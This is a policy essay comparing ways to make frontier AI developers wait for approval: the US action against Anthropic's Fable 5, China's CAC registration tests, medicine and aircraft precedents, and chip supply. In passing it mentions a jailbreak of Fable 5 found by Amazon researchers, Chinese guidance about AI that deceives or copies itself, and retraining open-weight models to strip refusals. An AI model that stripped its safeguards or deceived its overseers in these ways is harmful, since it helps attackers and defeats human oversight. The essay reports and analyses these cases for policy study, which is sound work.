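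Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that export controls can probably cover the weights, but doubt that ordinary use of a model is an export. The government's case is therefore strong when it applies the controls to employees who handle the weights, but weak when it applies them to a customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a contract.

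### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint).

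Legion dropped the case by the end of July because Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court has therefore ruled on whether the department acted lawfully. The department can still send such letters, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the route set out in the June order.

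Members of Congress had already written to the department on 18 June to ask about the worldwide licence requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which is still pending, would probably settle the argument about hosted models in the government's favour, but it would not set a standard for when a model is safe enough to release. Other bills come closer to doing that. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts at the problem, are also still proposals.

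### Why an importing state could not have done this

Lutnick's order applied by nationality and covered nearly everyone in the world, including foreigners living in the United States. As the R Street Institute put it, "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office." A company therefore could not comply by blocking one territory, which is enough to obey an importing state's rule.

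Another country could write an equally broad order. If Brazil forbade Anthropic to offer Fable 5 to anyone who was not Brazilian, Anthropic could block users in Brazil, ignore the rest of the order and lose only its Brazilian business. It could not ignore Lutnick's letter, because most of its computing is in the United States and its managers live there, where prosecutors can charge them.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until the end of the month. The EU has trouble regulating a model that a developer uses only in California, but the US Commerce Department can decide by letter which of the developer's engineers may use it. Since the weights are the part of a model that fits export law best, the department could keep this power even if a court ruled that customers' access is not an export.

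Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to control internal risk, however. The order left American employees free to keep using both models for any purpose, including designing more capable ones. Rozenshtein also points out that excluding foreign researchers could remove some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

Foreign governments had no part in this. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of some American allies, who had to wait while Washington and Anthropic negotiated. An American order also cannot restrict open-weight models from China, such as the one that reproduced Amazon's findings.

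### Compared with approval of a safety case

The government made two leading developers wait to release their models, but its process was quite different from how regulators approve a safety case in an industry such as nuclear power.

| | Approval of a safety case | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | What counts as safe enough | None | None |
| Burden of proof | On the developer, before release | On Anthropic, but only after release | On OpenAI in practice, though not in law |
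| Evidence | A written argument and test results | Amazon's report, then tests by Anthropic and the government | A preview for officials and government tests |
| Reasons | A written decision | None in the first letter, a short finding in the second | None published |
| Appeal | Usually to a tribunal or court | No route that anyone has tested | No formal decision to appeal against |

The lack of a standard probably did the most damage. A safety case for Fable 5 might have included the claim that the model had less than a specified chance per year of enabling a very destructive cyberattack. A jailbreak would then have mattered only if it undermined that claim. Without such a threshold, Anthropic and the government could agree on what Amazon's researchers had done and still disagree about whether it was serious.

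Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because older models could do the same. The companies writing the standard will have to follow it themselves, so a government would want to set its own thresholds.

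The burden of proof shifted to Anthropic during the dispute. On 9 June it could release Fable 5 without anyone's permission. From 12 June it had to apply for a licence to serve foreigners, under a procedure set out in Lutnick's letter, so for those weeks it was much like a company seeking pre-approval. Anthropic got the requirement lifted partly by making promises about future models, including early government access to them. By contrast, an authority deciding whether to approve a safety case would normally judge only the system submitted.

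An appeal would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because it had only agreed to a request.

### Whether this is licensing

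The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It worries that an administration working in secret could favour one company by approving its model and holding back a competitor's. It still thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

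The R Street Institute also calls the order against Anthropic the mandatory preclearance Trump had disclaimed, but it objects to the control itself as well as the secrecy. It thinks the shutdown encouraged other countries to build their own models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes any coercive power over releases. It fears that officials would hold models back until developers changed answers the government disliked. It also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models voluntarily since 2024. Voluntary testing works less well if officials find a serious problem and the developer refuses to act, as Sacks says happened with Fable 5.

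"Licensing in practice" is a fair description for a few of the most capable American models. No general rule requires government consent to release them, and a developer could legally have launched GPT-5.6 without asking. But after 12 June, it would have known that the government could cut off every foreign customer the same evening. This is legally weaker than pre-approval, and it leaves officials free to decide each time whether to intervene.

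In its protest on 12 June, Anthropic still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in an essay earlier that month and also asked for protection against political favouritism. The company has a commercial interest in such a statute because it would bind competitors too. Amodei would let the government block a model that outside assessors had found to pose unacceptable risks. Developers could still release a model before anyone had assessed it, unless the law also made them wait.

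## China's approval of AI services before public release

The American government made two developers wait in 2026 without a law that required approval. China has had a written approval procedure since August 2023, when the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research and development or tools that a company uses without offering them to the public.

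### How a service gets its registration number

Article 17 of the measures applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm.

The algorithm filing comes from older rules. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes three overlapping regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces the filing duty to the regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. In the filing, a provider describes what its algorithm does and how it has assessed the risks. The provider may file up to ten working days after launch, so the filing is only a notification.

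The security assessment has become the main hurdle to public release. A provider sends it to the local office of the CAC with an application to register its model, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. Local officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. They then pass the application to the national office, which can test the model again before issuing a registration number.

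An app that only calls a registered model through an API goes through a lighter procedure at the local office. Once live, the app must show users the model's name and number.

The measures set no deadline for registering a model and don't describe an appeal process. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation and needed months to pass. A rejected provider can change its model and apply again, but it can't lawfully offer the service to the public in the meantime. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, when the first group of approved services launched.

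The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's total was 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 at the end of 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC publishes the services that pass but not the ones it turns down, so outsiders can't work out how likely refusal is.

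### What the assessment tests

A national standards committee set out what the assessment covers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, published in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks and sets pass marks for samples of training data and of the model's answers. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

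| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Eight of the risks fall under "core socialist values", including obscenity and incitement to overthrow the state. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

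The committee then turned the document into a national standard. A draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, again covered training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The final standard took effect in November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, a provider that builds its service on another company's model must choose one that the regulator has already registered. A Chinese start-up therefore can't build a public chatbot on Claude or GPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI registers the model first.

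### Pre-approval without a safety case

China in effect requires approval before a new public chatbot is released. Chinese law calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence, but the service stays offline if the regulator does nothing. The developer also has to produce the evidence for the filing.

It is less clear that every new model has to wait for approval. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new registrations but only one change to an existing registration. Chinese developers update their leading models every few months, so either they register major versions as new services or many upgrades never go through the full procedure. In the second case, a company could register a modest model and later release a much more capable one under the same registration number.

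The assessment is also far from a safety case. The model has to pass tests on a fixed list of topics, but the developer doesn't have to explain why passing makes the system safe enough. A model can answer one forbidden question in twenty and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or political slogans, since each answer does limited harm, but it would be far too lax for biological weapons, where one good answer might be enough.

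Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that someone will use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but there is no test or pass mark for these dangers. A model that explained how to build a bomb would probably lose marks in the terrorism or violence categories, but the provider doesn't have to measure how much the model would help a determined attacker.

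Chinese authorities have paid more attention to frontier risk since 2025, but have mostly responded by issuing guidance. In September 2025 the standards committee published a second version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no threshold for a model to meet.

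The binding changes have mostly dealt with particular products and with content. 解 and colleagues list new measures in 2026 on AI that imitates a human companion, and the CAC's latest count includes one service of that kind. The law firm Merits & Tree describes an enforcement campaign that the CAC began in April against abuses of AI applications. Human Rights in China objects in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape how Chinese developers design their systems.

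China's experience is good evidence that a government can require approval for hundreds of AI services without crippling its industry. But it is weak evidence that officials can judge a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities, because the Cyberspace Administration of China registers about two services a day, and a serious review of one safety case could take a team of specialists weeks.

### Why developers comply and foreign models stay out

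A Chinese developer cannot avoid the approval process by moving abroad, because its staff and most of its computing are in China, and the app stores and cloud companies it depends on answer to the same authorities. Its Chinese rivals face the same procedure, so waiting for approval gives them little advantage.

The size of China's market also gives companies a reason to wait for approval. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

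China can do without foreign models partly because Chinese companies supply very good substitutes, such as Doubao. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025) cites Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on some standard tests shrank from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3%. Those tests had become easy for the best models, so they probably hid part of the real gap. By July 2026, Human Rights in China was reporting that Chinese systems beat the best from OpenAI and Anthropic on certain benchmarks. The Chinese government also values control over political content for its own sake, which few democracies could count as a benefit.

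The CAC is only part of the reason ChatGPT and Claude are missing from China. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer them there, and in 2024 OpenAI cut off Chinese programmers who had been using its API. Whether either company would submit a model to the CAC and wait for approval is therefore untested.

### Apple's search for a Chinese partner

Apple did want to launch in China. It is an American company, so China dealt with it much as an importing state would.

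*Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (iphonewalle, 2024) summarises a November 2024 Financial Times interview with a senior CAC official about Apple's options. The official said that a foreign phone maker with its own model faced a "difficult and long process", but that approval would be simple if it used a Chinese model that had already passed. Consistent with this, none of the 117 products that the CAC had approved by March 2024 came from a foreign developer, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in GZERO Media's *Why Apple’s having a rotten time in China*. GZERO Media adds that Apple was losing phone sales to Vivo and Honor, whose phones had AI built in.

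Apple talked to several Chinese companies and chose Alibaba as its partner. *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) quotes Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirming the choice in February 2025. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had stalled the application amid the trade war with the United States. In March 2026 Apple's AI features briefly went live by mistake, before the regulator had approved them.

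On 8 July 2026, the CAC registered a model called Apple Intelligence in the name of Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, for use on iPhones (陈, *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里*, 2026). Apple had trained a separate model for China, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (2026) notes that Apple is the first foreign company with permission to offer its own model in China.

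*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that after registration, Apple still needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, and got them by mid-October. In November the CAC's Shanghai office extended the registration to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026).

The approved product combines Apple's own models with Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Siri can pass some questions to Qwen if the user agrees (China Daily, *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December*, 2026). The product does not include the new Siri AI, which Apple is also keeping off European iPhones (Constantin, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, 2026). On 2 December, MacDailyNews still expected the launch that month, about two years after the American one (*Apple Intelligence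 features for China scheduled for December public release*, 2026).

China thus got a company as powerful as Apple to wait for permission and train a separate model, even though Apple's head office and main researchers are elsewhere. This counts against the idea that only the state where a developer is based can make it wait. But Apple had unusual reasons to be patient, because it needed the AI features to protect its phone sales and it makes many of those phones in China. A developer that sells only access to a model would have less to lose by staying out of China. China also didn't control the release of Apple's AI features in other countries, where Apple kept to its own schedule.

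### Open-weight models beyond either host's control

China's registration controls which services its residents can use. It doesn't clearly apply to publishing a model's weights, and it doesn't affect anyone abroad who downloads them. For example, an American company can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own servers without asking Moonshot or the CAC.

Users abroad can also undo the behaviour that the CAC tests. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. Similar methods can weaken a model's refusals to help with hacking or weapons. Even if Beijing required excellent safeguards against catastrophic misuse, users might remove them after downloading the model.

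The United States has not filled this gap, because its August framework does not cover released open models. The White House said that Chinese open-weight models need not take American safety tests, according to a headline in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a Chinese research centre for industrial security. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

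American officials have considered other tools. Axios describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using its trade blacklist, and the National Security Agency considered issuing an official warning against Chinese models. Such measures could make banks and cloud companies hesitate to use Chinese models, but would do little to stop a person from running one on a private computer or a company in Brazil from using one.

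A developer's home government has much more power before a model's weights are published than after. China could forbid its developers to release the weights of a dangerous model, and its list of restricted technology exports has included some AI technologies since 2020. The US government could try the same with American developers, but neither government can order the other country's developers to withhold a model.

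### Whether strict rules move users to the other host's models

American developers often warn that a slow approval process would drive their customers to Chinese competitors. Customers who care only about quality would have no reason to switch unless the wait for approval exceeded China's lag behind the United States. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and the US government makes every American model wait three months. If both countries keep improving at the same speed, the newest approved American model will still be three months ahead of the best Chinese one.

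Price can draw customers to Chinese models sooner. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models received about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than new American ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, partly because it was fast and cheap. Fear of losing access may also matter, since the shutdown of Fable 5 showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off overnight, and nobody can switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded.

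No comparable evidence shows that approval rules themselves drive customers away. Chinese models gained those downloads while American developers were still free to release any model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". Both claims are plausible, but neither Chan nor Venkatasubramanian offered figures on what customers did.

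Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the first half of 2026, although customers could already choose cheap Chinese models. The June shutdown was a weak test of whether customers would switch to them, because they could use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's instead. Distrust also keeps some customers from using Chinese models. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices, though a company can run the downloaded weights itself without sending data to China. A delay in the United States might even slow Chinese developers, if American officials are right that they train their models on American models' answers.

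If China adopted a strict rule, few people there could switch to ChatGPT or Claude, because neither is offered in China. Chinese developers would mainly risk losing customers abroad, and only if Beijing also applied the rule to open-weight releases and services offered abroad.

Commercial customers' choices are a poor guide to safety. Criminals will use whichever model helps most and refuses least, even if banks stay with approved American models for years. A Chinese open-weight model had already matched Fable 5 on the Amazon researchers' test, so an American approval rule could not keep that level of hacking skill from attackers, even if American developers kept nearly all their customers. The rule could delay attackers' access only to skills that no open-weight model yet has.

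## How small states require approval of foreign medicines and aircraft

China and the United States can make AI developers wait for approval partly because the developers are based there. But countries without a major drug or aircraft manufacturer routinely forbid the sale or use of foreign products they have not approved, and foreign companies still apply for approval. Under New Zealand's Medicines Act, companies cannot sell a new medicine without the health minister's consent. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, decides which types of aircraft it will register. These rules are the strongest counterexample to the claim that only host states could require an approved safety case before a frontier model is released.

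### How a small drug regulator relies on a larger one

A full review of a new drug takes a team of doctors, chemists and statisticians many months. Few countries have the resources to do that for every drug, so most use the reviews of a regulator that does, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency. Regulators call this reliance. The World Health Organization (WHO) supports it as a general principle in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). The WHO advises national regulators to concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for side effects and overseeing local distributors.

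The company still has to apply in each country. WHO (2018) set out a procedure for drugs that a strict regulator has already approved, in which the national authority can read that regulator's confidential assessment if the company agrees to share it. The authority then checks that the company is offering the same product, made in the same factories, and considers local differences such as climate. A tablet that keeps for three years in Copenhagen may spoil sooner in Lagos, so the company may have to submit extra data on heat and humidity. It also has to supply local labels, report side effects and tell the authority about later changes to the drug. The authority makes its own decision and can refuse.

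This can be quick. Forty-one national authorities had joined a similar scheme for diagnostic tests by late 2025, and the 38 registrations that WHO counted took 71 days on average.

### Why drugs reach some countries late

Drug companies don't always apply for approval, even in rich markets. Pharmacy Business reports a British industry estimate that about a third of the medicines licensed in the United States have no licence in Europe or Britain. That figure includes drugs whose makers never applied and any that regulators refused or were still reviewing. Medicines would be a poor precedent for AI if the approval requirement itself kept these drugs away, so it matters how much of the delay has other causes.

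In *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (2005), Danzon, Wang and Wang followed 85 new drugs launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998. They recorded when, if ever, each drug went on sale outside hospitals in 25 countries, and used the prices and sales of similar drugs to estimate what a company could expect in each country. Counting each drug in each country as one possible launch, companies had made only 55% of them by September 1999.

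| Country | Drugs launched, out of 85 | Average delay after first launch anywhere | Launched, out of 29 approved for the whole EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 73 | 4.2 months | – |
| Germany | 66 | 8.8 months | 21 |
| Denmark | 62 | 11.8 months | 22 |
| France | 45 | 14.9 months | 13 |
| Greece | 45 | 18.6 months | 12 |
| Japan | 13 | 23.5 months | – |

A small country could get more of the drugs than a large one. Austria got 54, none of them from an Austrian company, while France, with about seven times as many people, got 45. Market size made some difference. A 10% higher expected sales volume was associated with a 1.0% higher chance of launch in any given month, while a 10% higher price was associated with a 2.7% higher chance.

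The European agency had approved all 29 drugs in the last column for every EU country at once, so differences in approval can't explain why companies launched 23 in Sweden and only 5 in Portugal. Danzon and colleagues attribute the gap to negotiations over what public health systems would pay. A low price in Portugal can also cost a company money elsewhere, because wholesalers may buy the drug there and resell it in Britain, and other governments may demand the Portuguese price. In *Effects of Regulation on Drug Launch and Pricing in Interdependent Markets*, Danzon and Epstein likewise found a pattern consistent with companies delaying launches in low-price countries to protect prices in high-price ones. An AI developer would have a similar reason to stay out of a small market if it feared that other states would copy that market's approval rule.

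*Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (Kyle, 2007) reached similar conclusions from a larger sample. An earlier draft (Kyle, 2003) covers 1,604 drugs from 310 companies in 28 countries between 1980 and 2000, and estimates the chance each year that a company would launch a drug in a country where it was not yet on sale. Her coefficients imply that price controls lowered the odds of a launch by 17% to 28%. Companies that had already launched a drug in a country with price controls, such as France or Italy, were also less likely to launch it elsewhere. But Kyle warns that countries with price controls might also have stricter safety rules, in which case approval requirements would account for some of the effect.

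Both samples consist mostly of large or wealthy markets. *Patents, Price Controls and Access to New Drugs* (Lanjouw, 2005) studied 68 countries at all income levels and also found that price control tended to discourage quick launches.

*EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey* (Newton, Stoddart and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the European drug industry's association, EFPIA, covers 168 medicines that the European agency approved between 2021 and 2024. Approval was again the same for every EU country, but according to EFPIA, public health systems in the EU began paying for a new medicine 597 days later on average. The average wait ranged from 158 days in Germany to 1,110 in Romania. The industry has an interest in blaming governments for this wait, which can include months before the company asked for public funding. The survey also counts a medicine as available only if the public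 system pays for it, as the Belgian public insurer INAMI notes in its analysis.

Approval can cause long delays too, especially if a country demands new evidence. In the 2005 study, Japan had the highest expected prices but the fewest launches, so Danzon and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle was slow approval of either the drug or its price. At the time, Japan often wanted trials on Japanese patients. After 1962, when the United States began to require proof that a drug worked, it also received many drugs later than other industrialised countries. Companies kept applying in the United States, where they could expect large sales.

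The research therefore suggests that price and market size explain much of the difference between countries, at least where regulators accept the same evidence. This is encouraging for a small state that wants to require approval of AI models, because it would not have to set their price. But it would have to ask for little beyond what the developer had already prepared for others.

### Who approves an aircraft design

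An international treaty divides the work of approving aircraft between states. The state of design, which is the United States for Boeing, examines a new type of aircraft and issues a type certificate. Any other country whose airlines want to register the aircraft must then either accept that certificate or validate it with its own checks. The country of registration relies largely on the state of design's oversight, according to *What are the basic considerations for this policy?* (2017) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

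Countries differ in how much they check for themselves. CAA SMR, San Marino's aviation authority, accepts type certificates from the United States, the EU, Canada and Britain. It accepts Brazilian ones only if the United States, the EU or Canada has certified the type as well. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Airworthiness of Aircraft Part 2* (2019) turns the standards of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, into national rules. In Canada, which has an aircraft industry, Transport Canada's *Advisory Circular (AC) No. 521-011* bases the depth of the review on how well officials know the foreign authority and how complex or unfamiliar the aircraft is.

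Boeing applied to the American and European authorities for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and both approved it in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its team had concentrated on the features presented to it as new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had also underrated the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, which allowed a less rigorous safety analysis.

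### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

On 11 March, China became the first country to order its airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX. Chinese airlines had 97 of the 371 in service, according to Goh of Reuters. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reports that Chinese officials and pilots attributed the order to months of evasive answers from Boeing and the American authorities after the first crash.

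Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mongolia, Morocco and Singapore quickly followed, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still considered the aircraft safe. The EU and Australia suspended MAX flights on 12 March. New Zealand also suspended them, although only Fiji Airways flew the MAX there, Fortune (2019) reported. The FAA replied that no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding.

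The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, a few hours after Canada. The US Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the decision a retreat, after dozens of countries had acted. Both explanations may be right, because the evidence was new and few other regulators still allowed the aircraft to fly.

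The United States cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Europe waited until 27 January 2021, after Brazil and Canada, and China had still not cleared it, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). According to Wings Magazine, the European agency had set four conditions: investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, the agency had to approve Boeing's design changes, pilots had to be adequately trained, and the agency had to finish its own wider review of the design.

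That work covered much more than MCAS. EASA found that damage to a single bundle of wires could make the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, move without a command from the pilots. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. The agency also prohibited certain high-precision approaches in Europe because Boeing had not properly tested how the aircraft would fly them with faulty sensors.

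Boeing also agreed to add better protection against wrong sensor readings, first in a new version of the MAX and then in existing ones. The protection would take 20 to 24 months to develop, Fortune (2020) reported, so the agency let the MAX return to service without waiting for it. In December 2022 the US Congress required a similar retrofit.

Europe could make these demands because it had experts who could find the faults. It is the state of design for Airbus, so its aviation agency would need those experts even if it never reviewed a Boeing aircraft. Mongolia and Fiji could keep the 737 MAX out, but they had to leave the redesign to others.

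### Stopping a product at the border

Officials can refuse an unapproved aircraft permission to land. They can also seize unapproved medicines at customs, and pharmacies won't sell them and public insurers won't pay for them. Some people buy medicines illegally from abroad, but a drug company can't build much of a business on those sales.

Using a frontier model requires only an internet connection. If a small state refused to approve a model, its hospitals, banks and ministries would probably not use it, since they answer to local regulators. But a person who disguised their location could still use the same model that customers in California use.

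A more serious difference is that refusing an AI model protects a country's residents less than refusing a drug or an aircraft does. An unsafe drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and an unsafe aircraft harms the people on board or underneath, so a country that keeps either out protects its residents from most of the danger. But criminals abroad can still use a refused model to harm residents.

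Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the American drug regulator, and Carson Ezell ask in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether frontier models could be approved the way drugs are. They argue that the drug system fits AI poorly, partly because AI's risks can spread from one place to another.

### How long a company can afford to wait

A drug patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and Danzon and colleagues estimate that clinical trials take 5 to 12 years. That leaves roughly 8 to 15 years of protected sales, before counting the time regulators need or any extension of the patent. If ten years are left, a one-year delay in a small country takes away about a tenth of the company's protected selling time there. Aircraft designs stay on sale even longer. The first 737 entered service in 1968, and Boeing still sells newer versions of it.

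By contrast, a frontier developer may replace its model after only a few months. A patent also keeps copies of a drug off the market while the company waits for approval, but nothing stops competitors from overtaking an AI developer during the wait. Even the diagnostics scheme's 71 days would be too long for many models. A small state would probably have to decide within a few weeks, or approve a series of similar models together.

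### Tests that other countries accept

A drug company can submit largely the same clinical trials in most countries, because regulators broadly agree on what a trial should measure. Aircraft manufacturers follow detailed codes that the main authorities have spent decades making more alike. A small regulator can therefore read a foreign decision and understand what the company had to prove.

Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles to basing a frontier model's licence on required experiments. One is deciding what the "product" is, since other companies may adapt a model or build it into a larger system after its release. The other is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the possible harms, so it isn't clear which experiments would be enough. They think better tests and experience with milder AI regulation could help overcome some of these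 difficulties.

Small states also need another authority's decision to rely on, and no authority yet approves safety cases for frontier models. If the EU, for example, began to approve them, a small state could ask the developer for the same safety case and the EU's assessment of it. Suppose this cut the review to one month and the filing cost to $1 million. Under the illustrative figures used earlier for a small state, the developer would then file for a model that lasted a year, because it could expect $49.5 million in profit against $43 million in costs. It would still not file for a model that lasted only four months.

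Until such approvals exist, a small state could ask for a copy of the report that developers already send to the EU's AI Office. Providing a copy would take a developer little effort, though it might object to sharing confidential details with many governments. But a regulator that reviews only what a company has highlighted can miss the most dangerous part of the product, as happened with MCAS, and an AI developer may not know which of its model's abilities is the most dangerous.

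### Whether a refusal changes the product elsewhere

When a small country turns down a drug, the company can still sell it elsewhere. Aircraft buyers are more likely to care about other countries' decisions because airlines fly across borders. A 737 MAX that cannot land in Singapore, Sydney or Frankfurt is less useful to an airline based somewhere else, and harder to resell. Each new grounding in March 2019 therefore made the aircraft less valuable to customers in other countries.

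Most customers for a frontier model are less affected when a foreign government refuses to approve it. A company in Ohio loses nothing if Mongolia blocks the model it uses. A multinational bank might mind, because it wants the same tools in every office, but it could give staff in one small country a different model.

Even with the MAX, how far a demand spread depended partly on what it required. Boeing separated the wires on the whole fleet because the fault was in the aircraft itself. The ban on high-precision approaches remained a European rule because an airline could comply by following a different flight manual.

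## Chip supply, data centres and joint action by importing states

Frontier developers need chips that pass through several countries before reaching an American data centre. Some importing states make those chips or the machines that print them, and others host data centres. Importing states could also combine their markets and demand a single safety case. Supplying chips or machines, hosting data centres, or acting jointly might each give them more power than they have as separate customers.

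### The suppliers that frontier developers need

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the best ones using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an online market analysis, puts TSMC's share of leading-edge chips at 92% and the two Korean companies' combined share of high-bandwidth memory at about 88%. The exact shares are uncertain, but no developer could quickly replace any of these suppliers.

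guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that allied countries pool such chokepoints to win access to frontier models. They could use the same leverage to demand safety cases. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees that countries with a large role in chip supply have real leverage over AI development, but thinks that using it would be "economically suicidal".

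### What a supplier could make conditional

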